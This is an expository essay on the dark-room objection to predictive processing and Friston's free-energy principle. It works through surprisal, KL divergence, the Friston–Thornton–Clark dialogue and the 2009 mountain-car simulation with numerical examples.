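# The Dark Room Problem: Why Agents That Minimize Surprise Do Not Seek Dull Surroundings

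## Surprise, prediction and the origin of the dark-room objection

The dark-room problem is an objection to a family of theories in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, according to which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to keep the gap between prediction and input small. Many proponents also use this idea to explain action. They hold that people and animals move, eat and look around because doing so brings their input into line with their predictions. Critics reply that the easiest input to predict is no input at all. An agent that only avoided surprise ought therefore to find a dark, silent room and stay there until it starved, and hardly any animal behaves like that.

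Philosophers call this family of theories predictive processing. Its most ambitious member is the free-energy principle of Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. Friston holds that one can describe anything that keeps itself in existence as minimizing a quantity called free energy. Active inference is the account of action that he and others have built on that principle. Whether the dark room is a real difficulty for any of these theories depends a good deal on what they mean by "surprise", which differs from the word's ordinary meaning.

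### Surprisal and the models behind it

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, −ln p(o), measured in nats. Heads on a fair coin has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, a one-in-a-hundred event has 4.6, and an event that the model treats as certain has zero. Much of the literature shortens the word to "surprise", which is easily confused with the feeling. *The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) distinguishes the two with an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. When a magician smuggles an elephant on stage, the audience may well gasp, but the surprisal is modest because such things are not very improbable at a magic show.

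Surprisal also depends on the model used to make the prediction. *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013) points out that a context or model is always assumed, even when the formula omits it. A reading of minus ten degrees has low surprisal under a model of Helsinki in January and very high surprisal under a model of Cairo.

Entropy is the average surprisal of observations under their true distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a two-headed coin has zero. Observations in a room where nothing ever happens also have zero entropy.

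The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p, it is the sum over all outcomes x of q(x) ln [q(x)/p(x)], which is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. If an agent takes the nine-in-ten coin for a fair one, the divergence of the true distribution from the agent's is 0.37 nats. The agent's average surprisal is then 0.69 nats per toss, of which 0.33 comes from the coin's randomness and 0.37 from the agent's mistaken model (the figures are rounded).

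A generative model is an agent's probabilistic account of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent near a source of heat. The warmth on the agent's skin is the observation, the temperature of the source is the hidden state, and the model specifies how the temperature produces the warmth. The agent can run the model forwards to make predictions, and the paper treats perception as running it backwards, from the warmth to its likely cause.

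Precision is the inverse of variance, and it represents an agent's confidence in a prediction or an error. A thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees has a precision of 100. If the standard deviation is five degrees, the precision is 0.04, and a sensible agent will mostly ignore the readings. Sims gives the example of someone who wants to measure the long-term growth of tourism in Rio de Janeiro and counts tourists during the Olympics. The count is accurate but a poor guide to long-term growth, so it should change the estimate very little.

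### Two ways to remove a prediction error

When a prediction and an observation disagree, an agent can change either one. Lundh's review (2026) of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, gives an everyday example of each. Someone who thinks they see an apple looks more closely, finds that it is a frog, and revises the belief. Someone in a room that is too warm opens a window.

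The first route is the older one, and it began as an account of perception. A pattern of light on the retina is compatible with many different scenes, and the brain has to settle on one. On the predictive account, it does so with a generative model arranged in levels. Each level predicts the activity of the level below, and only the prediction error travels back up, where it corrects the higher level in proportion to the error's precision. High levels carry general knowledge about the setting. Sims imagines hearing a clatter from behind a door marked "KITCHEN" and recognizing it as pots and pans because of what he believes is behind the door.

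Theorists explain action with the same mechanism, except that the body moves to match the prediction. Before an arm moves, the brain predicts the sensations that the arm's muscles and joints would produce if the arm had already moved. The error would ordinarily correct this false prediction, but the brain assigns the error a very low precision, so the prediction stands and spinal reflexes move the arm until it comes true. Sims applies the same account to a walk to the cafeteria, which a predictive theorist would explain by the sights, sounds and touches that the walker predicts along the way.

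Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, showed that an agent can act to fulfil a confident prediction even when its environment would not otherwise behave that way. They simulated an agent whose generative model was a Lorenz attractor, a system of equations whose solutions loop endlessly around two centres without ever repeating. Every state in the simulated environment decayed to zero if left alone. But the agent predicted its own looping motion with a standard deviation of only 0.00034, so it removed the mismatch by acting, and drove itself around the attractor. It compensated when the researchers pushed it off course with an outside force, and its path hardly changed, but the looping stopped when they switched action off.

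This view was attractive partly because a single mechanism would account for both perception and action. Friston and colleagues also argued for it from survival. An organism, they reasoned, can exist only within a limited range of states; a fish, for example, dies out of water. An organism that keeps to a small range of states has a low-entropy distribution over them, and in the long run its average surprisal equals the entropy of its sensory input. So an organism that keeps its surprisal low from moment to moment also stays within its limits. They concluded that an organism must avoid surprisal to exist at all, and that adaptive behaviour can be explained without reward, value or utility.

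This is a broad conclusion to draw from the example of a fish. It also leads to the dark-room objection, because a dark room offers a small range of states and an unvarying input.

### Free energy as a stand-in for surprisal

There is a technical obstacle. To compute the surprisal of an observation, an agent would have to add up the probability of that observation under every hidden state that might have caused it. With two possible causes this is easy. With all the scenes that might lie behind a retinal image it is hopeless. Friston's solution, which comes from physics and machine learning, is to minimize a different quantity that an agent can compute. Let q(s) be the agent's current belief about the hidden states s, and p(s|o) the belief that an exact application of Bayes' rule would yield after the observation o. Variational free energy is then

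F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o).

The inequality holds because a KL divergence is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and the two are equal when the agent's belief is exactly right. The agent can calculate F because it also equals the sum over s of q(s) ln [q(s)/p(o,s)], which contains only the agent's belief and its generative model. F is a measure from information theory, and Friston and colleagues warn against confusing it with the free energy of thermodynamics.

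A small example shows how each of the two routes lowers free energy. An agent's model gives a 90 percent chance that the heater is on. The room feels warm nine times in ten when the heater is on and two times in ten when it is off, so "warm" has a probability of 0.83 and "cold" 0.17. If the room then feels cold, the surprisal is 1.77 nats. If the agent keeps its old belief about the heater, its free energy is 2.09. If it revises the belief by Bayes' rule, to a 53 percent chance that the heater is on, free energy falls to 1.77, the lowest it can go while the room feels cold. The agent can do better only by getting the room warm, which lowers the surprisal of what it feels to 0.19.

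Bruineberg and colleagues (2018), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, emphasize that only action changes surprisal itself, whereas perception tightens the bound on it. Their example is a person with a body temperature of 39.8 degrees. Someone who simply came to expect the fever would not live long, whereas going to the doctor might help. Anyone who thinks that survival requires low surprisal must therefore treat action as indispensable, and cannot fall back on perception when critics ask what sort of action the theory implies.

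The literature is still hard to read. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in the blog post *The lure of free energy*, complains that Friston is not very good at explaining what exactly the theory says. Lundh collects passages from the textbook that describe what organisms minimize as surprise, entropy, uncertainty, prediction error and free energy, and that acknowledge that the relations among these terms cause some confusion. The confusion matters for the dark room, which certainly has low entropy but does not necessarily score well on the other measures. Active inference has since added expected free energy, which an agent uses to score courses of action before taking them.

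### From Nirvana to the dark room

The idea behind the objection is older than the free-energy principle. Mumford (1992), in *On the Computational Architecture of the Neocortex II*, proposed that higher areas of the cortex send lower areas a reconstruction of their expected input, and that the lower areas send back only the features the reconstruction missed. In a footnote, Mumford remarked that the cortex is in some sense striving for perfect prediction, and compared this to Nirvana, "when nothing surprises you and new stimuli cause the merest ripple in your consciousness". Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, identifies the footnote as the original formulation of the dark-room problem, but notes that Mumford meant it as an observation and not as an objection. Mumford's hypothesis gave little reason to object, because it concerned the signals between cortical areas, and a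 cortex that only interprets its input does not control where the body goes.

The objection was almost inevitable once Friston had added action. In 2009, Friston and two co-authors reported that friends and colleagues who first heard the idea "invariably" replied that they should then close their eyes or "head for a dark room and stay there". Friston and his co-authors answered that this was partly right, and a nice description of going to bed, but that it could not last because dehydration or low blood sugar would eventually bring new surprises.

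Chris Thornton, an informatics researcher at the University of Sussex, published a critical comment on Friston the following year, *Some puzzles relating to the free-energy principle* (Thornton, 2010). Without mentioning a dark room, Thornton asks how a brain could resolve ambiguous input by minimizing free energy, and what free energy adds to the older notion of surprise. The comment's most durable point is that Friston's account is circular, because it lets agents form an internal structure that matches the world only if they already have one. Friston (2010), in *Some free-energy puzzles resolved*, answered that prior beliefs resolve ambiguity, that learning and natural selection shape the model's structure, and that free energy is useful because an agent can evaluate it but cannot evaluate surprise. The appeal to natural selection left open what behaviour the theory rules out if evolution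 can install whatever expectations an animal needs.

The dark-room problem got its name from *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), in which Friston and Thornton, together with Clark, wrote up their disagreement as a conversation.

If everything an agent does serves to minimize surprisal, the objection goes, then the ideal agent will look for surroundings in which nothing unpredicted can happen, and the safest choice is a place without any stimulation. But such a place has no food or mates. An agent that settled there would die without offspring, and real animals do not settle there. So something other than minimizing surprisal must drive at least some of what animals do.

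Sims notes that this argument tacitly assumes that every stimulus carries at least a little surprisal, simply because it is a change from the organism's previous state. Without that assumption, less stimulation need not mean less surprisal. A defender of the theory can reject the assumption, but then has to explain which stimuli are surprising and why. The other option is to give up the claim that all action minimizes surprisal and explain what else motivates the agent.

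Sims also thinks that people use the name "dark-room problem" for more than this one argument. Some critics mean that an agent which only avoids surprisal would have no reason to play or explore, even if it could be induced to leave the room. Others mean something closer to Thornton's worry that a theory loses its empirical content if it can be used to attribute suitable expectations to every species.

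### How much of behaviour the theory covers

A neuroscientist can believe that the visual cortex works by reducing prediction error without having a view on why people leave the house. Sims sorts the possible positions by scope and adds that individual researchers need not hold any of them consistently.

| Position | What the minimization of surprisal explains | Exposure to the objection |
|---|---|---|
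| Minimal predictive processing | Some perceptual processes | None, since it makes no claim about action |
| Mixed predictive processing | Some perceptual and motor processes | Partial, since other mechanisms may also drive action |
| Maximal predictive processing | All neurocognitive processes | Full |
| Free-energy principle | All biological processes, on several timescales | Full |

The minimal position is rare among philosophers, who mostly became interested in the theory because it promised to unify perception and action. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends the maximal position, himself calls the hypothesis "preposterous", because it implies that prediction is all the brain does. Clark is more cautious in the blog post *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*. Clark grants that a purely predictive creature might seem drawn to corners where its predictions "of darkness and silence and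 lack of food" all come true, but treats this and the other main worries about the theory as a question of scope, since prediction might be used throughout the brain or be one tool among several. When a reader asked for a system that the theory does not cover, Clark pointed to a digit-recognition network by Geoffrey Hinton, which learns by prediction but, once trained, passes signals in one direction only and predicts nothing. If parts of the brain work like that, evidence for prediction in learning or in vision does not show that prediction explains everything an animal does.

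The dark-room objection therefore counts only against the wide claim, and experiments on perception cannot answer it. The wide claim still has an advantage, because a theorist who applies the principle to evolution as well as to brains can appeal to a species' whole history to say which surroundings its members expect. But that theorist must also explain what minimizing surprisal means in organisms without a brain, and Lundh, who is otherwise sympathetic, balks at ascribing beliefs about likely events to bacteria. A theorist who combines prediction with other mechanisms avoids that difficulty but must say what each one does, and gives up much of the unity that made the theory attractive.

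## The dark room: an agent that prefers whatever is easiest to predict

Written out in steps, the dark-room objection runs as follows.

1. Premise: everything an agent does serves to minimize the surprisal of its sensory input.
2. Premise: every stimulus carries some surprisal, so input has the least surprisal where nothing stimulates the agent at all.
3. It follows that an agent able to reach a dark, silent room will go there and stay.
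4. Premise: animals able to reach such places do not, as a rule, stay in them.
5. So the first premise is false, and something other than minimizing surprisal drives at least some of what animals do.

Critics usually add that the agent would starve, but their argument does not depend on this. The evidence against the theory is how animals actually behave, and starvation only explains why natural selection would have removed any that behaved otherwise.

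The behaviour of animals shows only that the first two premises cannot both be true, and most defenders give up the second. Silence is sometimes the improbable event. For example, someone who lives beside a railway line may give a probability of 98 percent to hearing a train at ten past six in the morning. The noise of the train would then have a surprisal of 0.02 nats, compared with 3.91 nats for silence.

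A theorist could give up the first premise instead. *The Problems with Prediction* considers a brain that combines prediction with habits learned by trial and error, which need no model of why they work. An animal with a habit of taking the nearest reward would leave the room without relying on prediction. But Sims doubts that this combination is stable. Clark has suggested that a higher-level model controls when the brain relies on habit and when on prediction. If so, Sims argues, the model controls the habits too, so minimizing surprisal again drives everything the agent does and the objection applies in full.

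### Why not hide, why explore, and what would count as evidence

Sims calls the argument above the "negative problem". A defender can answer that what an agent avoids depends on what its model predicts, as with the train. But that answer raises what Sims calls the "positive problem". If an animal acts only to bring about what its model makes probable, it is hard to see why it would explore, play or take advantage of a windfall.

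Sims takes two examples from the neuroscientists Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw. If wolves ate deer because eating deer is their usual state, a wolf that came upon a sudden glut of deer would eat only its usual amount. By the same reasoning, a person who had been poor all their life would refuse a winning lottery ticket, since wealth would be a very improbable state for them. In both cases, the animal or person actually pursues the valuable outcome even though it is improbable.

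Sims replies on the theory's behalf that the model has many levels, and that the poor person's expectation of being fed and having resources is deeper than their expectation of poverty. The deeper expectation overrides the other, so they take the ticket. This may well be true of people, but a theorist could have explained a refusal just as easily by saying that the expectation of poverty was deeper. Sims calls this worry about empirical content the triviality problem.

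Klein, whose criticism Sims reports, objects that a tautology may give us reason to believe that something happens but cannot explain why. Klein considers the free-energy principle at best an idealization like the frictionless plane, false if taken literally and perhaps useful for suggesting hypotheses. Hohwy has answered that falsifiability is a disputed test of a good theory, and that the link between biological function and natural selection also looks like a matter of definition, though almost nobody thinks natural selection lacks empirical content. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a biologist can measure the depth of a finch's beak without first knowing which finches survived. For the free-energy principle to have the same standing, a researcher would have to be able to find out what an animal expects other than by watching what it does.

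### Friston's reply: surprise given a model

Friston, Thornton and Clark modelled their 2012 dialogue on the prologue to Arthur Eddington's *Space, Time and Gravitation*. Thornton speaks as an information theorist, Friston as a physicist and Clark as a philosopher.

Thornton imagines a spectator who arrives for a football match and finds all the players running around the edge of the pitch. The spectator can remove the surprise by deciding that this is an athletics meeting. But the running was surprising only because the spectator had assumed a football match, and it would be circular to explain that assumption by the reduction of surprise. If agents instead make no assumptions and go by how often each raw sensation occurs, their best policy is to block out sensation, or to move to the nearest dark room and never leave. Thornton concludes that the hypothesis that agents minimize surprise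 is either true by definition or implies that they behave "very stupidly indeed".

Friston answers by distinguishing two quantities. The entropy H(s) depends only on the sensations s, whereas H(s|m), their average surprisal given a model m, also depends on the model. A dark room minimizes H(s), but the theory is about H(s|m). (The argument requires H(s|m) to be the average of −ln p(s|m) over the sensations the agent actually receives, which information theorists usually call a cross-entropy.) Friston returns to the football ground for an example. A fan who finds it empty sees a very quiet scene, but will be surprised by it until they realize they have come a day early. Similarly, an agent whose model predicts rich and stimulating surroundings will find a dark room surprising and will leave as soon as it can.

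Friston has repeated this reply with other co-authors, and more confidently. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, call the problem "merely a misapprehension" about the meaning of surprise. They regard it as settled why agents do not seek out impoverished environments, but think a separate argument is needed to explain why agents actively explore. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, tie the model to an animal's characteristic states, those in which an observer would usually find a living member of the species. These include eating, sheltering, sleeping and mating for a rabbit, and a core temperature of about 37 degrees for a human body, so 29 or 41 degrees is both improbable and a sign of danger. They write that a long stay in a dark room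 is not characteristic of human beings, although a bat might expect one.

Friston gave a simpler reply in 2009, that dehydration and low blood sugar would themselves be surprising. Sims adds detail to it from research on how the brain senses the body. The reply works well for animals that eat and drink, but it is weaker in principle than the appeal to models. A critic can change the example to a dark room with a drip feed, whereas the appeal to models applies even to a room in which nothing changes.

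Friston's account implies that an animal with a suitable model should like the dark, and he mentions a real example, troglophiles, which have evolved to live in caves. They show that the reply is coherent, but they are poor evidence for the theory, since any account on which animals suit their habitats would predict cave animals in caves. A cave also differs somewhat from the room in the objection, since Clark describes the place that might suit such a species as dark "but nutrient-rich".

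Friston then admits that this argument is a tautology, and critics have quoted the admission ever since. A dark-room agent can exist only if some creature can survive indefinitely in dark rooms, which amounts to saying that such agents exist only if they can exist. Friston calls the tautology "deliberate" and compares it to natural selection, where a creature is here because it is fit and counts as fit because it is here.

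When Clark asks whether the hypothesis is a tautology, Friston answers "yes and no". It is a truism that agents which frequent unsurprising states are often in those states, but the free-energy principle also explains how this comes about. Agents cannot evaluate surprisal directly and must use a bound on it instead. This requires them to infer the causes of their sensations, and so to perceive. Thornton does not see how a particular way of bounding surprise could affect whether reducing it makes anyone live longer. Thornton seems to be right, at least about the dark room, because the need for a bound may help explain why animals perceive, but we cannot use it to predict where they will go.

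### Three lives

A small calculation shows how much the distinction between H(s) and H(s|m) matters. Suppose that evolution, or a researcher training a simulated agent, has given an agent fixed expectations about what it will observe each hour: darkness with probability 0.1, a meal with probability 0.6 and a walk with probability 0.3. These probabilities serve as the agent's goals and form its preference distribution p*(o). An hour of darkness then has a surprisal of 2.30 nats, a meal 0.51 and a walk 1.20. The agent can choose among three lives.

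| Life | Entropy of observations, H(s) | Expected surprisal given the preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Always dark | 0 | 2.30 |
| Always meals | 0 | 0.51 |
| Darkness, meals and walks in the preferred proportions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An agent that minimized entropy would be indifferent between constant darkness and constant meals, because neither varies, but an agent that minimizes expected surprisal ranks constant darkness last by a wide margin. Friston's reply therefore answers the objection as critics first stated it.

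But the agent chooses to eat forever, even though the mixed life matches its expectations exactly. If it swapped one meal in ten for a walk, its expected surprisal would rise from 0.51 to 0.58, and any other change would also raise it. This result doesn't depend on the numbers, because expected surprisal is a weighted average of the surprisals of the individual observations, and a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest item. So whenever one observation is more probable than the others and the agent can have it at will, the agent minimizes expected surprisal by having only that observation.

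Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, prove a general version of this. They compare two objectives for an agent with a distribution of desired observations. The first is to maximize the average log probability of its future observations under that distribution, which is the same as minimizing their expected surprisal. The second is to minimize the KL divergence between the distribution of its future observations and the desired one. In a numerical test, they gave the desired distribution two peaks, centred on 1 and 4, and let an optimizer shape the distribution of future observations. The optimizer concentrated that distribution in an extremely sharp peak at the most desired value under the first objective, but reproduced both peaks almost perfectly under the second.

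The reason is an identity that relates the two objectives:

expected surprisal = KL divergence from the preferences + entropy of the observations.

An agent that minimizes the left-hand side has to keep both terms on the right low. Friston's H(s|m) contains H(s) plus a penalty for departing from the model, so it is not really an alternative to H(s). The penalty makes the agent leave the dark room, but H(s) still favours an unvarying life, which leads the agent to the dining table.

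Friston offers a possible answer in the dialogue. He argues that because animals evolved in a changing world, their models must predict wandering from one sensory state to another. In a realistic model, the probability of a meal in a given hour would depend on what came before. Suppose that after a meal the agent expects a walk with a probability of 0.8 and another meal with only 0.05, and that after a walk it expects a meal with 0.7. Constant meals now produce 3.00 nats of surprise an hour, so the agent will not choose them. If it expects darkness to follow darkness with a probability of 0.3, constant darkness produces 1.20. The agent will instead alternate endlessly between meals and walks, at an average of 0.29 nats. This is certainly a better life, but the agent still never does the second most likely thing, and it is not drawn to a pleasure it considers improbable.

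Theories that have nothing to do with surprise face the same difficulty. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that for an artificial agent that maximizes an internal reward, the "dark room" is any state that offers a high reward. Its example is a machine rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, which it compares to Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. A defender of active inference could reasonably say that the theory is no worse off here than its rivals, but this would be a modest defence, because its supporters hoped it would explain adaptive behaviour better than reward does.

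Schwartenbeck and colleagues avoid the endless meals by having agents minimize the KL divergence. They write the value of a policy as the entropy of the outcomes it leads to plus their expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its prior probability. When one outcome is much better than the rest, expected utility matters more and the agent pursues that outcome. When several are about equally good, entropy matters more and the agent tries them all. They suggest that this is why people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars. The mixed life ranks first by KL divergence, with a value of zero.

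This is an attractive account of variety, but it changes what the agent is minimizing. The mixed life has an average surprisal of 0.90 nats, when the agent could have had 0.51. The agent even returns to the dark room for a tenth of its time, because its preferences allot that share to darkness. Schwartenbeck and colleagues nevertheless describe it as minimizing surprise. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, including Friston, are more careful in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020). They concede that "surprise minimization can lead to trivial solutions", and recommend minimizing the divergence partly because that does not. Once the two objectives are separated, however, the argument from survival no longer supports the theory directly. It holds that organisms must keep their surprisal low to stay within their limits, but gives no reason why they should accept more surprisal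 to match a distribution.

### A model that must not learn from the room

The preferences have been fixed so far, but the theory also holds that agents learn, and an agent that learned from its stay in the room might come to expect the dark. Suppose the probabilities above summarize ten past hours: one of darkness, six of meals and three of walks. Suppose also that the agent adds every new hour to the record. If someone locks it in the room for ten hours, the record will contain eleven hours of darkness out of twenty. The surprisal of darkness falls from 2.30 to 0.60, while that of a meal rises from 0.51 to 1.20, so the agent will stay if the door then opens. After ninety hours in the room, the surprisal of another hour of darkness is 0.09.

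*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024), which describes an artificial learning agent, reaches the same conclusion. If the designer sets the agent's preferences equal to whatever its learned model of the world predicts with confidence, the agent will stay where it expects the least surprise, which the paper identifies as the dark-room problem. The paper's remedy is to adjust a scaling parameter so that the agent picks actions likely to improve its model. An engineer can easily do this, but it amounts to giving the agent a different goal.

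Friston's reply therefore needs a model that is partly immune to evidence. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) blame the paradox on the habit of treating generative models as accurate models of the world. They prefer to treat them as economical descriptions, from the agent's own point of view, of how its movements and sensations go together. This seems sensible for animals, but it also means that "what the model predicts" can no longer mean "what is likely to happen", which is the meaning that made the word "surprise" plausible.

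Sims asks where the immune part of the model comes from. An animal cannot have learned it from regularities in its surroundings, because species that share the same surroundings differ in these expectations. So it must be innate. But if the brain represents an innate expectation like any other, prediction errors should gradually weaken it. If the expectation is instead a fixed feature of the body, such as metabolism, prediction errors would not weaken it, but we would still need to explain how a metabolism takes part in the brain's calculations. Sims thinks the free-energy principle can help, because it treats bodies and genes, as well as brains, as carriers of a model, and natural selection as the process that improves the model. Natural selection would then provide most of the explanation, and Thornton had already questioned whether it could explain that much.

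### Four robots at a football match

Thornton imagines "cambots", camera robots that are supposed to record a football match from good angles. They all act to reduce surprise, but each works out probabilities in its own way. Thornton then supposes that a blob of pink pixels appears in the top right-hand corner of the picture.

| Robot | What determines the probabilities | Surprise at the pink blob | What the robot does |
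|---|---|---|---|
| MIN1 | How light falls on solid objects | Intermediate: pink is possible in a stadium but not very likely | Moves about to sharpen the edge of the blob, and crashes into a barrier |
| MIN2 | The statistics of the image itself, under which pictures made of blobs are the most likely | Very low | Nothing |
| MIN3 | The texture of neighbouring pixels | High: a patch without texture is improbable | Wanders the stadium at random until it finds a tartan flag in a back room |
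| MIN4 | Events in the world, roughly as people understand them | Extremely high: the blob is a pink elephant on the pitch | Flees in search of somewhere more predictable |

None of the four robots films the match. MIN3 has found something like a dark room, although the ideal room for a robot of its kind contains a tartan flag. Thornton argues that one could go on inventing such robots indefinitely. Unless something determines how an agent assigns its probabilities, "reduce surprise" is compatible with almost any behaviour.

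Clark doubts that the choice is so free. If the robots had to survive and reproduce, selection would remove those whose way of measuring surprise led them into barriers. Friston agrees, and argues that each robot's assumptions are part of its model and that only one of the infinitely many possible models will have the lowest average free energy. Evolution, or a designer of camera robots, would select the robot with that model. In Friston's view, this selection also minimizes free energy, but over models rather than over beliefs or actions. The principle thus prescribes "a unique (optimum) agent for each environment".

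This may not select the right robot, because MIN2, which does nothing, registers the least surprise at the blob. A designer would reject MIN2 because it takes bad pictures. Friston could reply that designers scrap bad camera robots, and that a scrapped robot has failed to keep its free energy low for long. But then designers are selecting robots for good pictures, and the appeal to free energy only redescribes the result.

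Clark also argues that we can't say which robot has the lowest average free energy without specifying a niche, meaning a job for the robots to do, and a period over which to take the average. Clark finds nothing in the theory that fixes either. Friston replies that the job is to minimize free energy over time, "nothing more, and nothing less", and that an agent which minimizes it at every moment also minimizes its lifetime average. That would be true if the moments were independent, but an action that keeps surprisal low now can raise it later. For example, if an agent with the mixed preferences above has a meal in front of it and minimizes surprisal hour by hour, it has no reason to look for more food until the larder is empty.

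The period over which surprise is averaged matters for the dark room too. Friston says that if someone specified an environment, the principle could be used to specify its best inhabitant, because the specification is itself a model and no other model of that environment will have a lower free energy. For a sealed dark room, the best inhabitant is an agent that expects darkness and is never surprised. No agent could do better over an afternoon. But this agent will be dead in a few weeks, which counts against it only if we have already decided to average over more than an afternoon.

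Clark also asks which of the many species in a wood is optimal, since all of them seem well enough adapted. Friston answers that one could rank woodland creatures by their average surprise if one could measure their sensations, because average surprise is the entropy of their sensory states over time. An animal whose senses distinguish only two states, each present half the time, has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while one that distinguishes eight equally common states has 2.08. All else being equal, creatures that notice less would rank higher, and biologists would not accept that as a ranking of fitness. Thornton suspects that Friston has mistaken a measurement for a property of the world. Friston accepts that surprise depends on the observer, but holds that the observer with the lowest average surprise is still the best one for its environment.

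The dialogue ends without agreement. Clark concludes that for creatures like us the dark room "is simply not an attractor", and that we still have to explain how we became such creatures. Friston believes the mathematics already covers this. Clark accepts that evolution works under the constraint of minimizing free energy, but thinks that many features of the human mind may be due to accidents of history and culture, and that only empirical work can show how many. Thornton's main objection is that the free-energy principle does not explain these accidental influences, yet depends on all of them working. Friston compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not by itself describe the course of a river. He promises to look for a better model if, within a few years, nobody has explained perception, planning, exploration and the rest through free energy alone. Both he and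 Thornton expect computer simulations to help settle the question.

### The objection restated

More than a decade later, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raised the objection again in *Living on Earth* (2024), in a passage that Lundh quotes. Godfrey-Smith writes that if the aim were to smooth the flow of experience and reduce surprise, the thing to do would be to stay in a dark room and come out as little as possible. He argues that perception and action must have some further point, because staying in the room has so little appeal and is a biological dead end.

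Lundh thinks the criticism is misplaced, and gives four reasons. First, surprise is always relative to a model, and models differ between species and individuals, so one has to ask what each agent is minimizing. Second, people who enter a dark room turn on the light, as Friston remarked in a 2018 interview, because this resolves their uncertainty about what is in it. Third, cave animals have different models and behave differently. Fourth, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston acknowledge in their textbook that organisms usually have to accept some short-term surprise, for instance when they build something new, to have less in the long term.

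The first and third reasons repeat Friston's 2012 reply, and they answer Godfrey-Smith if "reduce surprise" means "reduce stimulation". The appeal to long-term surprise improves on the dialogue, where Friston said that agents could simply minimize free energy from moment to moment. The light switch belongs to a different argument, about the value of information. That argument does not depend on darkness being improbable, since people turn on the light even in a cellar they expected to be dark.

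Lundh writes that people would not stay in the room because their generative models contain preferences as well as predictions, including a preference for light over darkness and a motivation to explore by eye. Elsewhere in the review he insists that prescriptions cannot be reduced to descriptions. Godfrey-Smith could accept all of this, because if people leave the room because they prefer light and like to look around, there is more to life than reducing surprise, unless a preference is just a kind of prediction. Lundh concludes that the objection "obviously does not affect" the free-energy principle, but also that psychologists need a much more detailed understanding of what generative models are.

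## The mountain car: a simulated agent trained to expect success

If people leave the dark room because of what their models lead them to expect, then an agent with only suitable expectations should be able to do something useful. In 2009, Friston and colleagues built such an agent to solve a standard test problem from reinforcement learning without receiving any reward. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

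The problem is to park a car on a hill. The car starts in a valley, and its engine can push it forwards or backwards with a force of up to one unit. Partway up the hill, gravity matches the engine's maximum force, so a car that drives straight at the goal rolls back down. It has to back up the opposite hill first and use the momentum from the descent to reach the goal. In the version in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, the valley floor is at position −0.5, gravity matches the engine at 0, and the goal is at 1.

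The valley floor is this simulation's closest equivalent to a dark room. A car that stops there will stay there, and its sensor readings for position and speed will remain the same indefinitely.

### Sixteen trials with the engine off

Friston and colleagues began by changing the landscape. The force on their simulated car is the sum of gravity, friction, any outside push, and a term σ(a + c). Here a is the agent's action, c is an extra force that depends on the car's position and speed, and σ is a function that keeps their combined effect between −1 and 1. In the ordinary landscape c is zero, and the car comes to rest on the valley floor. The researchers adjusted c so that the valley floor repelled the car and, without a driver, the car would in the long run spend its time at or near the parking place.

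Because σ limits both the engine and the extra force c, this force could not push the car straight uphill. It had to take the car up the opposite hill first, so the agent experienced a route that its own engine could reproduce.

The agent then learned how the altered landscape behaves. Its generative model had the same form as the real equations, but without a term for action, and it had to infer the values of c from slightly noisy readings of position and speed. It had 16 trials of 32 seconds each, all with the engine off. On every trial, a random push disturbed the car, and the agent observed the car leave the parking place and return. By the end, its learned values roughly matched the true values of c, so it expected the landscape to carry it to the goal.

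The researchers then set c back to zero, switched the engine on and prevented further learning. A car on the valley floor now expects to start rolling backwards, but its sensors detect no movement. The engine removes this mismatch by pushing the car backwards. The agent keeps fulfilling its predictions in this way as the car climbs the opposite hill, runs back down through the valley and climbs to the parking place. It does this without comparing routes or looking ahead. Once there, it has to keep applying a small force, because the real hill does not hold a car in that position. When the researchers added a strong, unexpected wind, the engine countered it and the car still parked.

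The agent did worse as the precision of its learned expectations fell. At first it rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed. At lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the hill, and eventually it failed to overcome gravity.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model predicts a speed of 0.5 metres per second backwards while the sensors read zero. The agent estimates its speed by averaging the two, weighted by precision. If the prediction is a hundred times as precise as the sensors, the estimate is 0.495, and the engine has to make up almost the whole difference. If the sensors are a hundred times as precise as the prediction, the estimate is 0.005, and the engine has to do almost nothing.

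Friston and colleagues compare this loss of movement to Parkinson's disease and suggest that dopamine may encode the precision of such expectations. The result also qualifies the reply to the dark-room objection. An agent that expects something better than the valley floor will leave only if it holds that expectation confidently enough to outweigh the evidence of its senses.

### Who chose the parking place

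Friston and colleagues emphasize that their agent needed only a few trials. In *A theory of cerebellar learning as spike-based reinforcement learning*, an agent that learned a version of the same task from reward took hundreds of attempts to reach the goal. But that agent had to discover the route, whereas the 2009 agent had already ridden along it 16 times.

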